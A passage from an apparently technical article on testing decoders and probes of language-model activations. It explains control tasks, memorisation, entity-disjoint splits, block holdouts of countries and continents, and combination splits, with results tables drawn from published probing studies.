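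Measuring selectivity also changed a comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher only because word identity is easier to decode from it. Later papers also report selectivity. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, report 96 per cent on parts of speech and 63 per cent on random labels, and accept their probe because of the 33-point difference.

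These control scores are high because the same words occur in training and in the test. Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible control score is s + (1 − s)c, where s is the share of test words that also occur in training and c is the accuracy from guessing. For the 200 people with random countries, a random row split makes s almost 1, so a decoder that memorises the training data can score nearly 100 per cent. An entity-disjoint split makes s zero, which lowers the best possible score to c, or 10 per cent.

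No decoder, however large, can predict Mohammad Aziz's random country better than chance. The experimenter draws each person's country separately, after the target network has finished training, so neither his activations nor the countries of the people in the decoder's training set carry any information about his.

*To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gives an example. It assigned random labels of 0 or 1 to 1,000 activation vectors and cross-validated a probe on them. Accuracy averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 for the three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53. The same probe reached at least 0.99 when distinguishing real images from blank ones. Because each sample had its own random label, memorising the training labels couldn't help the probe on held-out samples. The control therefore shows that the real-versus-blank result isn't an artefact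 of the fitting procedure, but it doesn't show that the probe is bad at memorising labels.

Under an entity-disjoint split, selectivity is accuracy minus chance, and the control task no longer measures how much a decoder can memorise. The task can still be used to detect leaks. If a decoder beats chance on random labels for held-out people, something has leaked, perhaps through a row on the wrong side of the split or a preprocessing step that used the test labels. With 40 test people and ten countries, the score from one run has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so the experimenter should repeat the check with fresh labels and average the scores. The check will also miss an unresolved alias, because "M. Aziz" would be treated as a separate person and given his own random country.

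### Comparing seen and unseen words

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020), by Rosa and colleagues, measures memorization with the real labels. A word's activations depend on its sentence, so the experimenter has to assign whole sentences to either training or test, and common words will occur in both. One could score only the test words that never occurred in training, but most of these are rare and may be harder for other reasons.

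To solve this, they divide the training sentences into two random halves and train the probe on one of them. "Seen" words occur only in that half, and "unseen" words occur only in the other. Because the split is random, neither group should be rarer or harder on average. The difference in accuracy between seen and unseen test words then measures how much the probe relied on memory.

They tried this on a Czech-to-English translation network, again with parts of speech. On the network's input embeddings, which are the same for a word in every sentence, the difference between seen and unseen words ranged from 24 points with 50 training sentences to about 4 with 30,000. On the encoder's output, which depends on the sentence, the difference never exceeded 5 points. It disappeared for a linear probe trained on 30,000 sentences, which scored 95.8 per cent on seen words and 95.9 on unseen ones. Memorization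 therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce and the vectors make the word easy to identify. A test with 160 training people has little data, and a vector from a short text containing only a name probably makes the person easy to identify.

The test hardly ever covers common words, as Rosa and colleagues acknowledge, because a word that occurs in n training sentences has a chance of roughly (1/2)ⁿ of falling into the unseen group. This problem doesn't arise with invented people, because the experimenter decides who appears in which text. If we hold out 40 people and one template, we can score the decoder in that template on the 160 training people and on the 40 test people. Both groups come from the same random draw and the template is new for both, so the difference in accuracy estimates how much the decoder gains from having been trained on the same people. The score on the 40 test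 people excludes that gain.

### Whose memory the test measures

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalising probes for memorisation. They point out that the best possible model for a control task is a lookup table, which returns the stored tag for a known word and the most common tag for any other. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising when people who know a language have also memorised much of it, including every word they know.

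Their alternative is to treat probing as estimating mutual information, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R), where H is entropy. This measures how much knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the answer T. Any probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, experimenters should always use the most accurate probe available, and there is no difference between a representation that encodes the task and a probe that has learned it.

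They then conclude that with a perfect probe, we would learn about the language and nothing about the network, because activations are computed from the sentence and can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. In their experiments on eleven languages, the network BERT gave a better estimate for parts of speech than simple word embeddings in only five.

This argument is valid, but it assumes that someone has the lookup table. If each person has a unique name and a fixed country, as with Mohammad Aziz and Pakistan, the name determines the country. The mutual information between names and countries is then as high as it can be, even if we assigned the countries by lottery. But in that case, a person who had never seen the table would learn nothing about the country from the name. They would need to have memorised the table, and the test is meant to find out whether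 the target network has.

The reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that a test should penalise memorisation in the decoder but not in the target network. Everything the target network has learned about these 200 people is memorised, so a test that penalised that would be useless. An entity-disjoint split keeps the test people's labels out of the decoder's training data and leaves the target network's memory intact.

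The objection does hold against using selectivity to choose a decoder, since a rule that favours weak probes may reject a stronger one that the facts require. With entity-disjoint data, the experimenter can follow the advice to use the best probe, and judge "best" on people who were not in the probe's training data. A small probe may still be preferable because a fact that a simple decoder can find is probably in a form that later layers could use. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction is worth studying, although they don't offer a measure of it.

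### Invented people with random attributes

Allen-Zhu and Li built an experiment around this distinction. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The employer determines the place of work, and they drew the other five attributes independently and uniformly. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and between about 100 and 1,000 options for each of the other four. Each person has a six-sentence biography, with each sentence drawn from about 50 templates.

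They then trained networks on the biographies of all 100,000 people, but on questions and answers about only half of them, and tested the networks on questions about the other half. To answer, a network has to learn from the first half what a question such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" means, and then retrieve the answer from a biography it was trained on. Networks trained on a mix of biographies and questions from the start answered 86.6 per cent of the test questions exactly. The figure was 77.7 per cent on a second version with more natural biographies written by a language model.

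When the network instead learned one biography per person first and trained on the questions only afterwards, it could reproduce the biographies but struggled to answer questions about the held-out half. Changing the network's size or the training settings didn't help. Accuracy rose considerably if the biographies had appeared in several wordings or with their sentences in different orders. A random row split could easily have hidden this failure, because training on questions about a person can teach the network the answers directly.

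In these tests, the network that answers is also the one that learned the biographies, so a correct answer shows that its weights contain the fact, but not which words' activations the fact can be read from. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with their nearly linear probes. After the network trained on varied biographies, the probes could read almost all of a person's attributes from the activations at that person's name. After it trained on a single version of each biography, the attributes were spread over the biography's other words and could not be read from the name alone.

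A decoder may score low on held-out people because the vectors it reads don't contain the facts being tested. For example, a network may have memorised Mohammad Aziz's biography word for word and still produce a vector for "My name is Mohammad Aziz" that contains nothing about Pakistan. The decoder's failure would then accurately reflect the vector, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network hadn't learned the fact. To test a decoder fairly, an experimenter should train the target network on varied biographies and confirm that it can recall each fact from the name.

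The entity split is decisive here because the attributes are random. A person's birth date can't be predicted from their name or from other people's birth dates, so a decoder that guessed would, on average, get fewer than one of 50,000 test people's birth dates right. If an external decoder that had never trained on the biographies got many of them right, the information would have to come from the target network.

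The exception is the place of work. A decoder can learn from the people in its training set that employees of Meta work in Menlo Park. If it then reads "Meta" from the activations for a test person, it can fill in the city. So a correct city shows that the target network's activations encoded the employer or the city, and the entity split doesn't distinguish between the two.

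## Holding out whole groups of entities

An entity-disjoint split has the same weakness wherever a fact about an entity can be inferred from its group. For example, a decoder trained on French towns can give a rough latitude for a French town it has never seen. It only needs to get "France" from the target network, because it can learn the rough latitude of French towns from its training labels.

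### One coefficient per country

Take three invented countries, Arden, Brenn and Corva, whose towns lie around latitudes 60, 40 and 10. Suppose the network's activations contain three numbers, a, b and c, that mark a town's country. The number a is 1 for towns in Arden and 0 for all others, and b and c do the same for Brenn and Corva. The activations carry nothing else about location. A linear probe trained on towns from all three countries learns the formula 60a + 40b + 10c, which puts every new town at the centre of its country:

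| Test town | True latitude | Probe trained on all three countries | Probe trained without Corva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Arden | 62 | 60 | 60 |
| Southern Arden | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Northern Brenn | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| Southern Brenn | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| Northern Corva | 12 | 10 | 50 |
| Southern Corva | 8 | 10 | 50 |

The first probe's latitude predictions are never off by more than 3 degrees, and its R² is 0.99, even though the network does not represent the latitude of any entity. The numbers 60, 40 and 10 in the probe's weights came from its labels.

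If the experimenter leaves Corva out, c is zero in every training row, so ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, leaves its coefficient at zero. The probe then predicts its constant term, 50, for both Corvan towns, which is halfway between the two training countries and about 40 degrees too far north. A probe on a network that stored latitude itself would do much better, because it would only have to learn to convert the stored number into degrees, and Arden and Brenn are enough for that.

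### The block holdout

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, raised the country objection to their own results and introduced the block holdout to test it. They ran the names of places, people and works through the Llama-2 models, took the activation at each name's last token, and fitted ridge regressions to predict coordinates or dates from it. The probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 on 39,585 places around the world under an ordinary split.

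For the block holdout, they removed one country, state or other block from training, tested the probe on that block, and averaged the results over all the blocks. They scored each prediction by its proximity error. If the probe puts Lyon 300 km from where it really is, the proximity error is the fraction of entities whose predicted positions are closer than that to the real Lyon. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones score 0. Gurnee and Tegmark chose this measure because an error of 500 km matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. The ranges below cover the three sizes of Llama-2:

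| Dataset | Block held out | Error when the block is in training | Error when it is held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.068–0.071 | 0.156–0.170 |
| US places | State | 0.121–0.144 | 0.188–0.192 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262–0.331 | 0.433–0.473 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | Century | 0.115–0.129 | 0.119–0.133 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | Decade | 0.105–0.147 | 0.122–0.158 |
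| News headlines (publication date) | Year | 0.182–0.258 | 0.200–0.264 |

The error for world places more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probes performed close to chance on New York City. They were already weak there without the holdout, with an R² between 0.22 and 0.36. The city also has only five boroughs, so each holdout removes a large part of the map. Results on the three time datasets hardly changed.

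Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probes put the held-out countries and states. The predictions tended to be in the right direction relative to the rest of the map, but not at the right absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the probes read features the network had learned, but memorised how to convert the network's coordinates into human ones. They acknowledged that membership features could still explain the results if those features form a hierarchy that crosses borders. For example, a feature for "French-speaking" would help a probe place France after training on Belgium and Switzerland.

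A network could also store the latitudes of cities and of lakes in unrelated directions, so Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole types of entity as well. For the largest model, the error on world places rose from 0.113 to 0.147, and the error on historical figures stayed at 0.149. The error on songs, films and books rose from 0.159 to 0.271, although the predictions still ranked the works well by date. They suspected that the probe's predicted dates were biased for the held-out type.

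*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) later probed many more models on the same world places, but it used the original ordinary split instead of the stricter test. Its R² values therefore can't distinguish a model that represents where places are from one that represents only which country each place is in.

### What word statistics already contain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reanalysed the world places and historical figures using static word vectors. A static word vector is a list of numbers for one word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text, and it is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the same split, so no network processed the name.

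These averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2. On year of death they reached 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84. Much of a good score can therefore be reached without any network computation. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had similarly found that older, smaller language models often predicted coordinates no better than static vectors did.

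To see what the extra accuracy of the larger models consists of, Barenholtz compared them with a group oracle. The oracle is told each test place's true country and answers with the average coordinates of that country's training places. For historical figures, it is told the century and answers with the average year of death. Barenholtz also measured how well each probe orders items within their own group, by subtracting the group averages from predictions and true values and correlating what is left. The table gives latitude before longitude and includes Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model:

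| Input to the probe | R², places | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Group oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The oracle has no information about where a town lies within its country, yet it has a higher R² than every language model. Almost all the variation in latitude, longitude and year of death lies between groups, so R² mostly measures whether a probe gets the country or century right. When Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for that place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

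Language models show a similar pattern when they answer in words. *GPSBench* (2026) gave them coordinates and asked for the place. They identified the right country 59 to 97 per cent of the time, but the right city only 1 to 23 per cent.

Part of the language models' advantage comes from working out which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this with static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each of which belongs to one identified entity. For entities that have such a vector, the article vectors reached an R² of 0.79 on both coordinates, about the same as Pythia, and 0.80 on year of death, about the same as Llama-2's 0.82. But their median error on places was 2,450 km, compared with 760 km for Llama-2. The article vectors also have an advantage in this comparison, because the experimenter has already identified the entity.

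Llama-2's activations contain information about position within a country, not only about which country a place is in. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that a linear map could predict from country membership, then trained a new probe on the remainder. R² fell to almost zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The ordinary probe captures position within countries poorly, probably because the differences between countries dominate its fit.

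### Continents and periods

Holding out one country leaves its neighbours in training, and a prediction that lands near them still scores well on proximity error. By Barenholtz's counts, each continent has between 7 and 31 per cent of the places. If a probe put a held-out country at a random spot in the right continent, roughly half of that continent's places would be closer to the target than the prediction, giving a proximity error of about 0.04 to 0.15. A probe could therefore match the errors of about 0.16 that Gurnee and Tegmark found for held-out countries by identifying only the continent.

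Barenholtz held out whole continents, and divided the historical figures into five periods with about equal numbers of people. The median errors were:

| Held-out group | GloVe word vectors | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa (degrees of latitude / longitude) | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
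| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| *Random split, all places* | *12 / 34* | *3 / 8* |
| Died 935 BC to 1150 (years) | 644 | 509 |
| Died 1151–1385 | 174 | 133 |
| Died 1386–1599 | 156 | 108 |
| Died 1600–1814 | 183 | 97 |
| Died 1815–2021 | 398 | 337 |
| *Random split, all figures* | *174* | *101* |

Pooled over the five continents, Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the word vectors scored between −0.40 and −0.94. Pooled over the five periods, Llama-2 reached 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe scored −0.11 and Word2Vec, another set of word vectors, scored −0.16. Barenholtz concludes that no representation in the study generalises well to whole missing groups.

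A negative pooled R² means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the average of all the true values. But that average includes the held-out group, so it can't be calculated from the probe's training data. Suppose there are five groups of equal size and all the variation lies between them. Each group is then 5/4 as far from the average of the other four as from the average of all five, so a probe that always predicted the average of its training labels would have an R² of 1 − (5/4)², or −0.56. If some of the variation lay within groups, its R² would be closer to zero. Most of the variation in year of death lies between the five periods, so even the word vectors' −0.11 and −0.16 are probably better than this constant guess would score.

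### Why a failure is hard to read

A probe tested on the Americas has to predict longitudes that hardly occur in its training labels, because almost nothing else lies so far west except some Pacific islands. A linear probe can fail at this extrapolation even if the network encodes where the places are.

Llama-2's median error is between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, which have training data on both sides, and 337 years for people who died after 1814. A probe that always answered "1814", the last year in its training labels, would have been at most 207 years out. So the probe's predictions fall far earlier than 1814, which may reflect how it was fitted more than what Llama-2 knows about the nineteenth century.

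The good results in the middle periods are also weak evidence. A guess of 1707 for everyone who died between 1600 and 1814 would be at most 107 years out, so an error of 97 years doesn't show that the probe can order people within that period. Even the word vectors do about as well on the middle periods as on a random split, perhaps because people in neighbouring periods share much of their vocabulary. The random-split figure also includes the earliest period, where errors are largest, so the comparison makes the middle-period results look better than they are.

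A probe can also fail because of the shape of the network's code. If a network stores latitude along a curve, a straight line may fit it well over the training range and badly beyond it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) studies this by testing extrapolation on simulated networks, which receive an encoding of two known numbers between −1 and 1. The probe trains on points within 0.8 of the centre and is tested on the others. This is a sensible test of whether a code is linear, but an auditor who wants to find out whether a network knows something should count a curved code as knowledge.

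Longitude is also a problem because it wraps around the globe. Pythia's median error for Oceania is 181 degrees, although no two points on Earth are more than 180 degrees of longitude apart. An experimenter can avoid this by training the probe to predict a point on a sphere and measuring the error in kilometres.

Testing a new group and a new range of labels separately can show which one caused a failure. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) does this for materials with three splits. One tests new structural groups whose property values lie within the training range, another tests familiar groups with values outside the range, and the third combines both changes. For latitude, the experimenter could hold out a country surrounded by training countries, then the northernmost places regardless of country, and then a country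 at the edge of the map. If the probe succeeds only on the surrounded country, extrapolation is the likely cause of the failures.

### Scores for a held-out group

R² is a poor score within a single held-out group because it divides the squared error by the variation among that group's true values, which may be small. Suppose a better probe predicts 13 and 17 for the two Corvan towns at latitudes 8 and 12. It orders them correctly and is only 5 degrees out on each, but its R² within Corva is −5.25. The same 5-degree error on all six towns in the three countries would give an R² of 0.94. For this reason, Barenholtz reports median errors for each group.

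Replacing the group's average with the training average creates the opposite problem. Chemists use this version to test models on new compounds. *Chemometric QSAR Modeling and In Silico Design of Antioxidant NO Donor Phenols* notes that the score rises as the test values move away from the training average. If the training average is 50, a probe that puts both Corvan towns 20 degrees too far north still scores 0.75, which is above that paper's threshold of 0.5.

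A more useful report gives the median error for each held-out group in degrees, kilometres or years, along with the error on the same items when their group is in training and the error of a constant guess from the training labels. The average signed error shows whether the whole group has shifted in one direction, and the correlation within the group shows whether its items are still in the right order. In the Corvan example, the signed error is 5 degrees north and the order is right. Such shifts are common elsewhere too. When *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) held out all compounds of one chemical element at a time, every model overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and fluorine compounds.

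### Choosing the groups

Experimenters should choose groups according to the shortcut they want to rule out. If a decoder could learn one latitude per country, each group should include at least one whole country. Even in an ordinary split, smaller sets of related entities should stay on the same side. Gurnee and Tegmark, for instance, kept works by the same creator together, and did the same for New York locations within the same building complex.

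Ecologists also have to decide how large held-out groups should be, because nearby sites tend to have similar species and climates. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, simulated species on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where they could calculate a model's true error on new landscapes. Random splits greatly underestimated this error. Holding out square blocks gave better estimates, but the blocks had to be substantially wider than about 10 cells, the distance over which the model's errors were correlated. Another solution is to test on one site and train only on sites beyond a certain distance from it. For countries, this would mean leaving the held-out country's neighbours out of training.

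Larger groups force more extrapolation, so Roberts and colleagues advise making blocks no larger than necessary. If a test fold must contain several blocks, they suggest spreading them out in a checkerboard pattern so that the training set still covers the full range. An experimenter can also try groups of several sizes, such as countries, clusters of neighbouring countries and continents, and plot the error against the distance to the nearest training place to see how far the decoder generalises.

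Holding out a whole group doesn't always make a test harder. In the study of materials, models did well on held-out elements across much of the periodic table. Roberts and colleagues tested a habitat model on tracking data from 43 elk. Holding out whole animals made the model look notably worse than a random split did, but choosing held-out animals whose home ranges didn't overlap with those of the training animals made no further difference. If a decoder's score stays the same when we move from an entity-disjoint split to a group holdout, either the decoder wasn't relying on the group or entities similar to the held-out ones remained in the training set. Comparing the activations of the held-out entities with those of their nearest training neighbours helps to tell which.

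The number of groups limits the evidence more than the number of entities does. Five continents provide only five tests, even if they contain thousands of towns, so the experimenter should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole groups. The experimenter must also choose the layer without using the held-out groups. Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance for these tests because the original training set contained every continent and period.

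Holding out groups can change the ranking of methods, as the grouped split did for ScientistQA, so every method in a comparison should be tested on the same held-out groups. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates. Models given the coordinates as text were best at recovering descriptions of the training locations, but models given a continuous numerical encoding of the location did better in regions withheld from training.

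## Holding out combinations of entity and relation

Entity-disjoint splits and group holdouts test a decoder on people and places absent from its training data. A combination split tests it on new pairings of entities and relations that each appeared in training. For example, a split might withhold only Mohammad Aziz's sport, so the decoder still trains on other facts about him and on other people's sports.

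### Building the split

We can lay out the facts as a table with one row per entity and one column per relation, and number each cell with the round in which we will test it. With four people and four relations, the numbers could be:

| | Country | Food | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad Aziz | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Maria Silva | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Jonas Weber | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Aiko Tanaka | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

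In round 1, the test cells are Mohammad Aziz's country, Maria Silva's board game, Jonas Weber's sport and Aiko Tanaka's food. Each row and each column has one test cell and three training cells, so every person and every relation still occurs in training. The numbers shift by one place from row to row, so the same is true in the other rounds. After four rounds, each with a newly trained decoder, every cell has been tested once.

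The same pattern works for 200 people and six relations. Each of the six rounds trains on 1,000 facts and tests 200, with 33 or 34 from each relation. All five templates of a fact go in the same split, either training or test. Real tables have gaps, and an entity with only one known fact can't be tested this way, because holding out that fact would remove the entity from training. For every test cell, the experimenter should therefore count the training cells in the same row, in the same column, and in that column with the same value.

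The split differs from an entity-disjoint one only if a single decoder handles several relations. Suppose each relation has its own probe. In the round that tests Mohammad Aziz's sport, the sport probe has not trained on any examples about him, just as in an entity-disjoint split, because his country label was used to train a different probe. A verbalizer, by contrast, trains the same weights on all the questions.

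If such a decoder succeeds, it can combine a known entity with a known relation. It must distinguish the question about sport from the others and give an answer that was never paired with this person in its training data. But it may still have inferred that answer from his other attributes.

### Remembering the country and inferring the language

Suppose we have 200 cities and four relations, including country and main language. In 180 of the cities, the main language is the usual one for the country. The other 20 are exceptions, like French-speaking Montreal in mostly English-speaking Canada. In each round, half of the cities have both their country and their language in training, so a decoder can learn which language usually goes with each country. When we test a city's language, its country is in training, so the decoder can answer with the usual language of the country it memorized. A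 decoder that does this will be correct for 180 of the 200 cities over the four rounds, or 90 per cent, and it needs the activations only to identify the city.

A decoder that reads the language from the activations and gets nine in ten right everywhere would also score 90 per cent. But on the 20 exceptions, the first decoder gets none right and the second gets about 18. The experimenter should therefore score the exceptions separately, after checking that the target network gets them right. If the network wrongly represents English as the main language of Montreal, a decoder that reads it correctly will also answer "English".

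The most thorough remedy is to invent the entities and draw each attribute independently, as Allen-Zhu and Li did for most of their attributes. Even then, one attribute can seem to predict another by chance. With 200 people, ten countries and ten sports, each country has about 20 people, and its most common sport will have four or five followers by luck. A table that predicts each country's most common sport would therefore be right about 22 per cent of the time on the facts used to build it, but only 10 per cent of the time on facts left out.

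With real facts, the experimenter can measure how well one attribute can be inferred from others by training a baseline that never receives activations. To predict a city's language, the baseline takes the city's other training values as input and learns from cities whose language is in training. Some of those cities may have their country in the test set, so the baseline must accept "missing" as an input value. In the example above, this baseline would reach about 90 per cent, and only a higher score from the decoder would be evidence that it does more than infer one attribute from another.

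Some pairs of relations are so closely linked that it is better to remove one. Inverse relations express the same fact in two directions, so "the capital of France" and "the country whose capital is Paris" fill two cells of the table. A rotation that ignores this will usually test one cell while the other is in training. Symmetric relations such as marriage cause the same problem within a single column, since Anna's spouse is Ben and Ben's spouse is Anna. Otherwise, the experimenter can put the linked cells in the same round.

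Near-duplicate relations are harder to notice because their names differ. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, examined a widely used dataset that lists both a capital and a largest city for 18 countries. In nine of them, these are the same city, so a decoder that has memorized the capitals can give the right largest city for half of the countries. Rohweder and colleagues kept the other nine and looked for more countries whose capital is not their largest city. They rejected nine of the 22 they tried to add because the language model under study gave the same city as both capital and largest city. For those countries, even a perfect decoder couldn't have shown that it distinguishes the two relations.

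A stricter test adds new entities. The experimenter can set aside 40 of the 200 people and, in each round, hold out different cells from the other 160. Each round then tests the decoder separately on 160 untrained facts about familiar people and 240 facts about new people. If the 40 are a random draw, the difference between the two scores estimates how much the decoder gains from memory. The decoder could still read a new person's country from the activations and predict the sport from the country.

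### Decoders that use only half of the question

A decoder can also score well by ignoring either the entity or the relation. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) found this kind of failure in classifiers that received vectors for two words, x and y, and had to decide whether x implies y, as "cat" implies "animal".

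Levy and colleagues first split the pairs at random and trained classifiers that were told only which word y was. Such a classifier can do nothing except remember how often each y had appeared in a true pair. They then made a lexical split, which divides the vocabulary into training words and test words and keeps only pairs that fall entirely on one side. This discarded about half of each dataset. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of true pairs that a classifier finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct:

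| Dataset | Random split, identity of y only | Random split, with word vectors added | Lexical split, best classifier | Lexical split, vector of y only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | .346 | .437 | .408 | .375 |
| BLESS 2011 | .960 | .960 | .665 | .637 |
| Baroni 2012 | .638 | .802 | .774 | .663 |
| Turney 2014 | .644 | .747 | .696 | .649 |
| Levy 2014 | .302 | .370 | .324 | .324 |

On BLESS, memorizing y was enough to score .960, and the word vectors added nothing. The lexical split prevented this memorization, and the best score fell to .665. Even then, a classifier given only y came within 5 points of the best one on four of the five datasets. Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned which words are typical categories, such as "animal", whatever the other word was. The lexical split alone couldn't reveal this, because a new word can also look like a category.

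They confirmed it by mixing up the true test pairs to make false ones, such as "banana" with "animal". If the classifiers had learned the relation, they would have rejected these. But they accepted mismatched pairs at about 0.935 times the rate for true pairs, so a classifier that accepted 80 per cent of the true pairs would accept about 75 per cent of the false ones.

The cause lies partly in how the classifiers combined the words. A linear classifier that takes the two vectors side by side scores x and y separately and adds the scores, so the sum doesn't depend on whether x and y fit each other. Levy and colleagues tried a version that included the similarity of x and y. It accepted fewer mismatched pairs, at 0.618 times the rate for true pairs, but its overall scores were only slightly better.

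The same approach gives two baselines for a decoder of facts. The relation-only baseline receives the question but not the entity, so the best it can do is give the most common value for that relation, such as "cricket" for every question about sport. The entity-only baseline receives the activations but not the relation. If it must give one answer per person, it can be right about at most one of the six attributes, unless two attributes share a value. It is stronger if it ranks all values and we take the highest-ranked sport when the question is about sport. We should train each baseline from scratch on the same split, as Levy and colleagues did. Blanking out part of the input to a finished decoder may lower its accuracy just because it wasn't trained on such input, which would make the shortcut look weaker than it is.

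Yes-or-no questions need a third baseline, which sees only the proposed answer. If "cricket" is the right answer more often than "skiing", a decoder can learn to output "yes" whenever cricket is proposed. The mismatched-pair test applies unchanged. The experimenter pairs each person with another person's sport and checks that the decoder outputs "no".

A decoder that uses both the entity and the relation may still only add a score from each for every possible answer. This often works. Aziz's vector can raise the scores of both biryani and cricket, and a question about sport can raise the scores of all sports, so cricket gets the highest total. Testing whether a decoder does more than this requires two relations with the same range of answers and two people whose answers are swapped. Suppose Anna was born in Paris and lives in London, while Ben was born in London and lives in Paris. The decoder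 gets both of Anna's answers right only if the question about birth raises Paris relative to London more than the question about residence does. It gets both of Ben's right only if the opposite is true. Each question adds the same scores for both people, so a decoder that only adds scores must get at least one of the four answers wrong.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

Tests of new combinations have a longer history in research on language learning. SCAN, a dataset that Lake and Baroni published in 2018, pairs commands such as "turn left twice and jump" with sequences of actions. Some of its tests use words that training rarely included, and others use longer sequences than those in training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced such hand-picked tests with a measure that applies to any split. They also built CFQ, a set of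 239,357 questions about films, people and companies that a model must translate into database queries.

The idea is to keep the parts equally common in training and test while making their combinations as different as possible. For example, training might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The parts are the same on both sides, but they appear in new combinations. Keysers and colleagues call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. If an item makes up a share p of the training set and q of the test set, the divergence between the two sets is

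D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α),

where the sum runs over all items. It is 0 if the two sets have the same shares and 1 if they have no items in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets equally. For compounds, α is 0.1, so that the main question is whether a test compound occurs in training at all, and its exact frequency there matters less. A greedy algorithm builds the split by adding examples to training and test in turn, keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02 and making compound divergence as large as it can. On CFQ this reached about 0.7. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three kinds of network:

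| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

These were 2019 networks trained only on the task, so their low scores are weak evidence about current language models, but the close link between accuracy and compound divergence carries over. On CFQ, compound divergence explained 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length explained 11 to 22 per cent.

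*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies the measure to a simpler grid of 97 verbs and 300 nouns that label actions in videos, keeping atom divergence below 0.02 and compound divergence above 0.6. A table of entities and relations is a similar grid, but while the same verb and noun can label many clips, each pair of entity and relation has only one cell, which goes either to training or to the test. Every combination split therefore has a compound divergence of 1, so the measure can't be used to tell easy splits from hard ones.

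For facts, a more useful compound is a pair of values that belong to the same entity, such as Canada and English. Suppose there are two countries with equally many cities, and every training city speaks its country's usual language. We can then vary the test while keeping both countries and both languages equally common:

| Test cities that speak the usual language | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Accuracy of inferring language from country |
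|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Half | 0 | 0.46 | 50% |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0% |

All three tests are valid combination splits, but the shortcut fails completely only on the last. The experimenter can calculate the divergence before training any decoder and can raise it by including more exceptions in the test.

Keysers and colleagues also advise against tuning a model on validation data that has the same kind of new combinations as the test, because they want to measure how the model handles combinations it wasn't prepared for. A decoder test usually has a different purpose, which is to find out whether the answers come from the target network, so the validation set should still have its own held-out cells, like the test set.

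### Linear maps from entity to value

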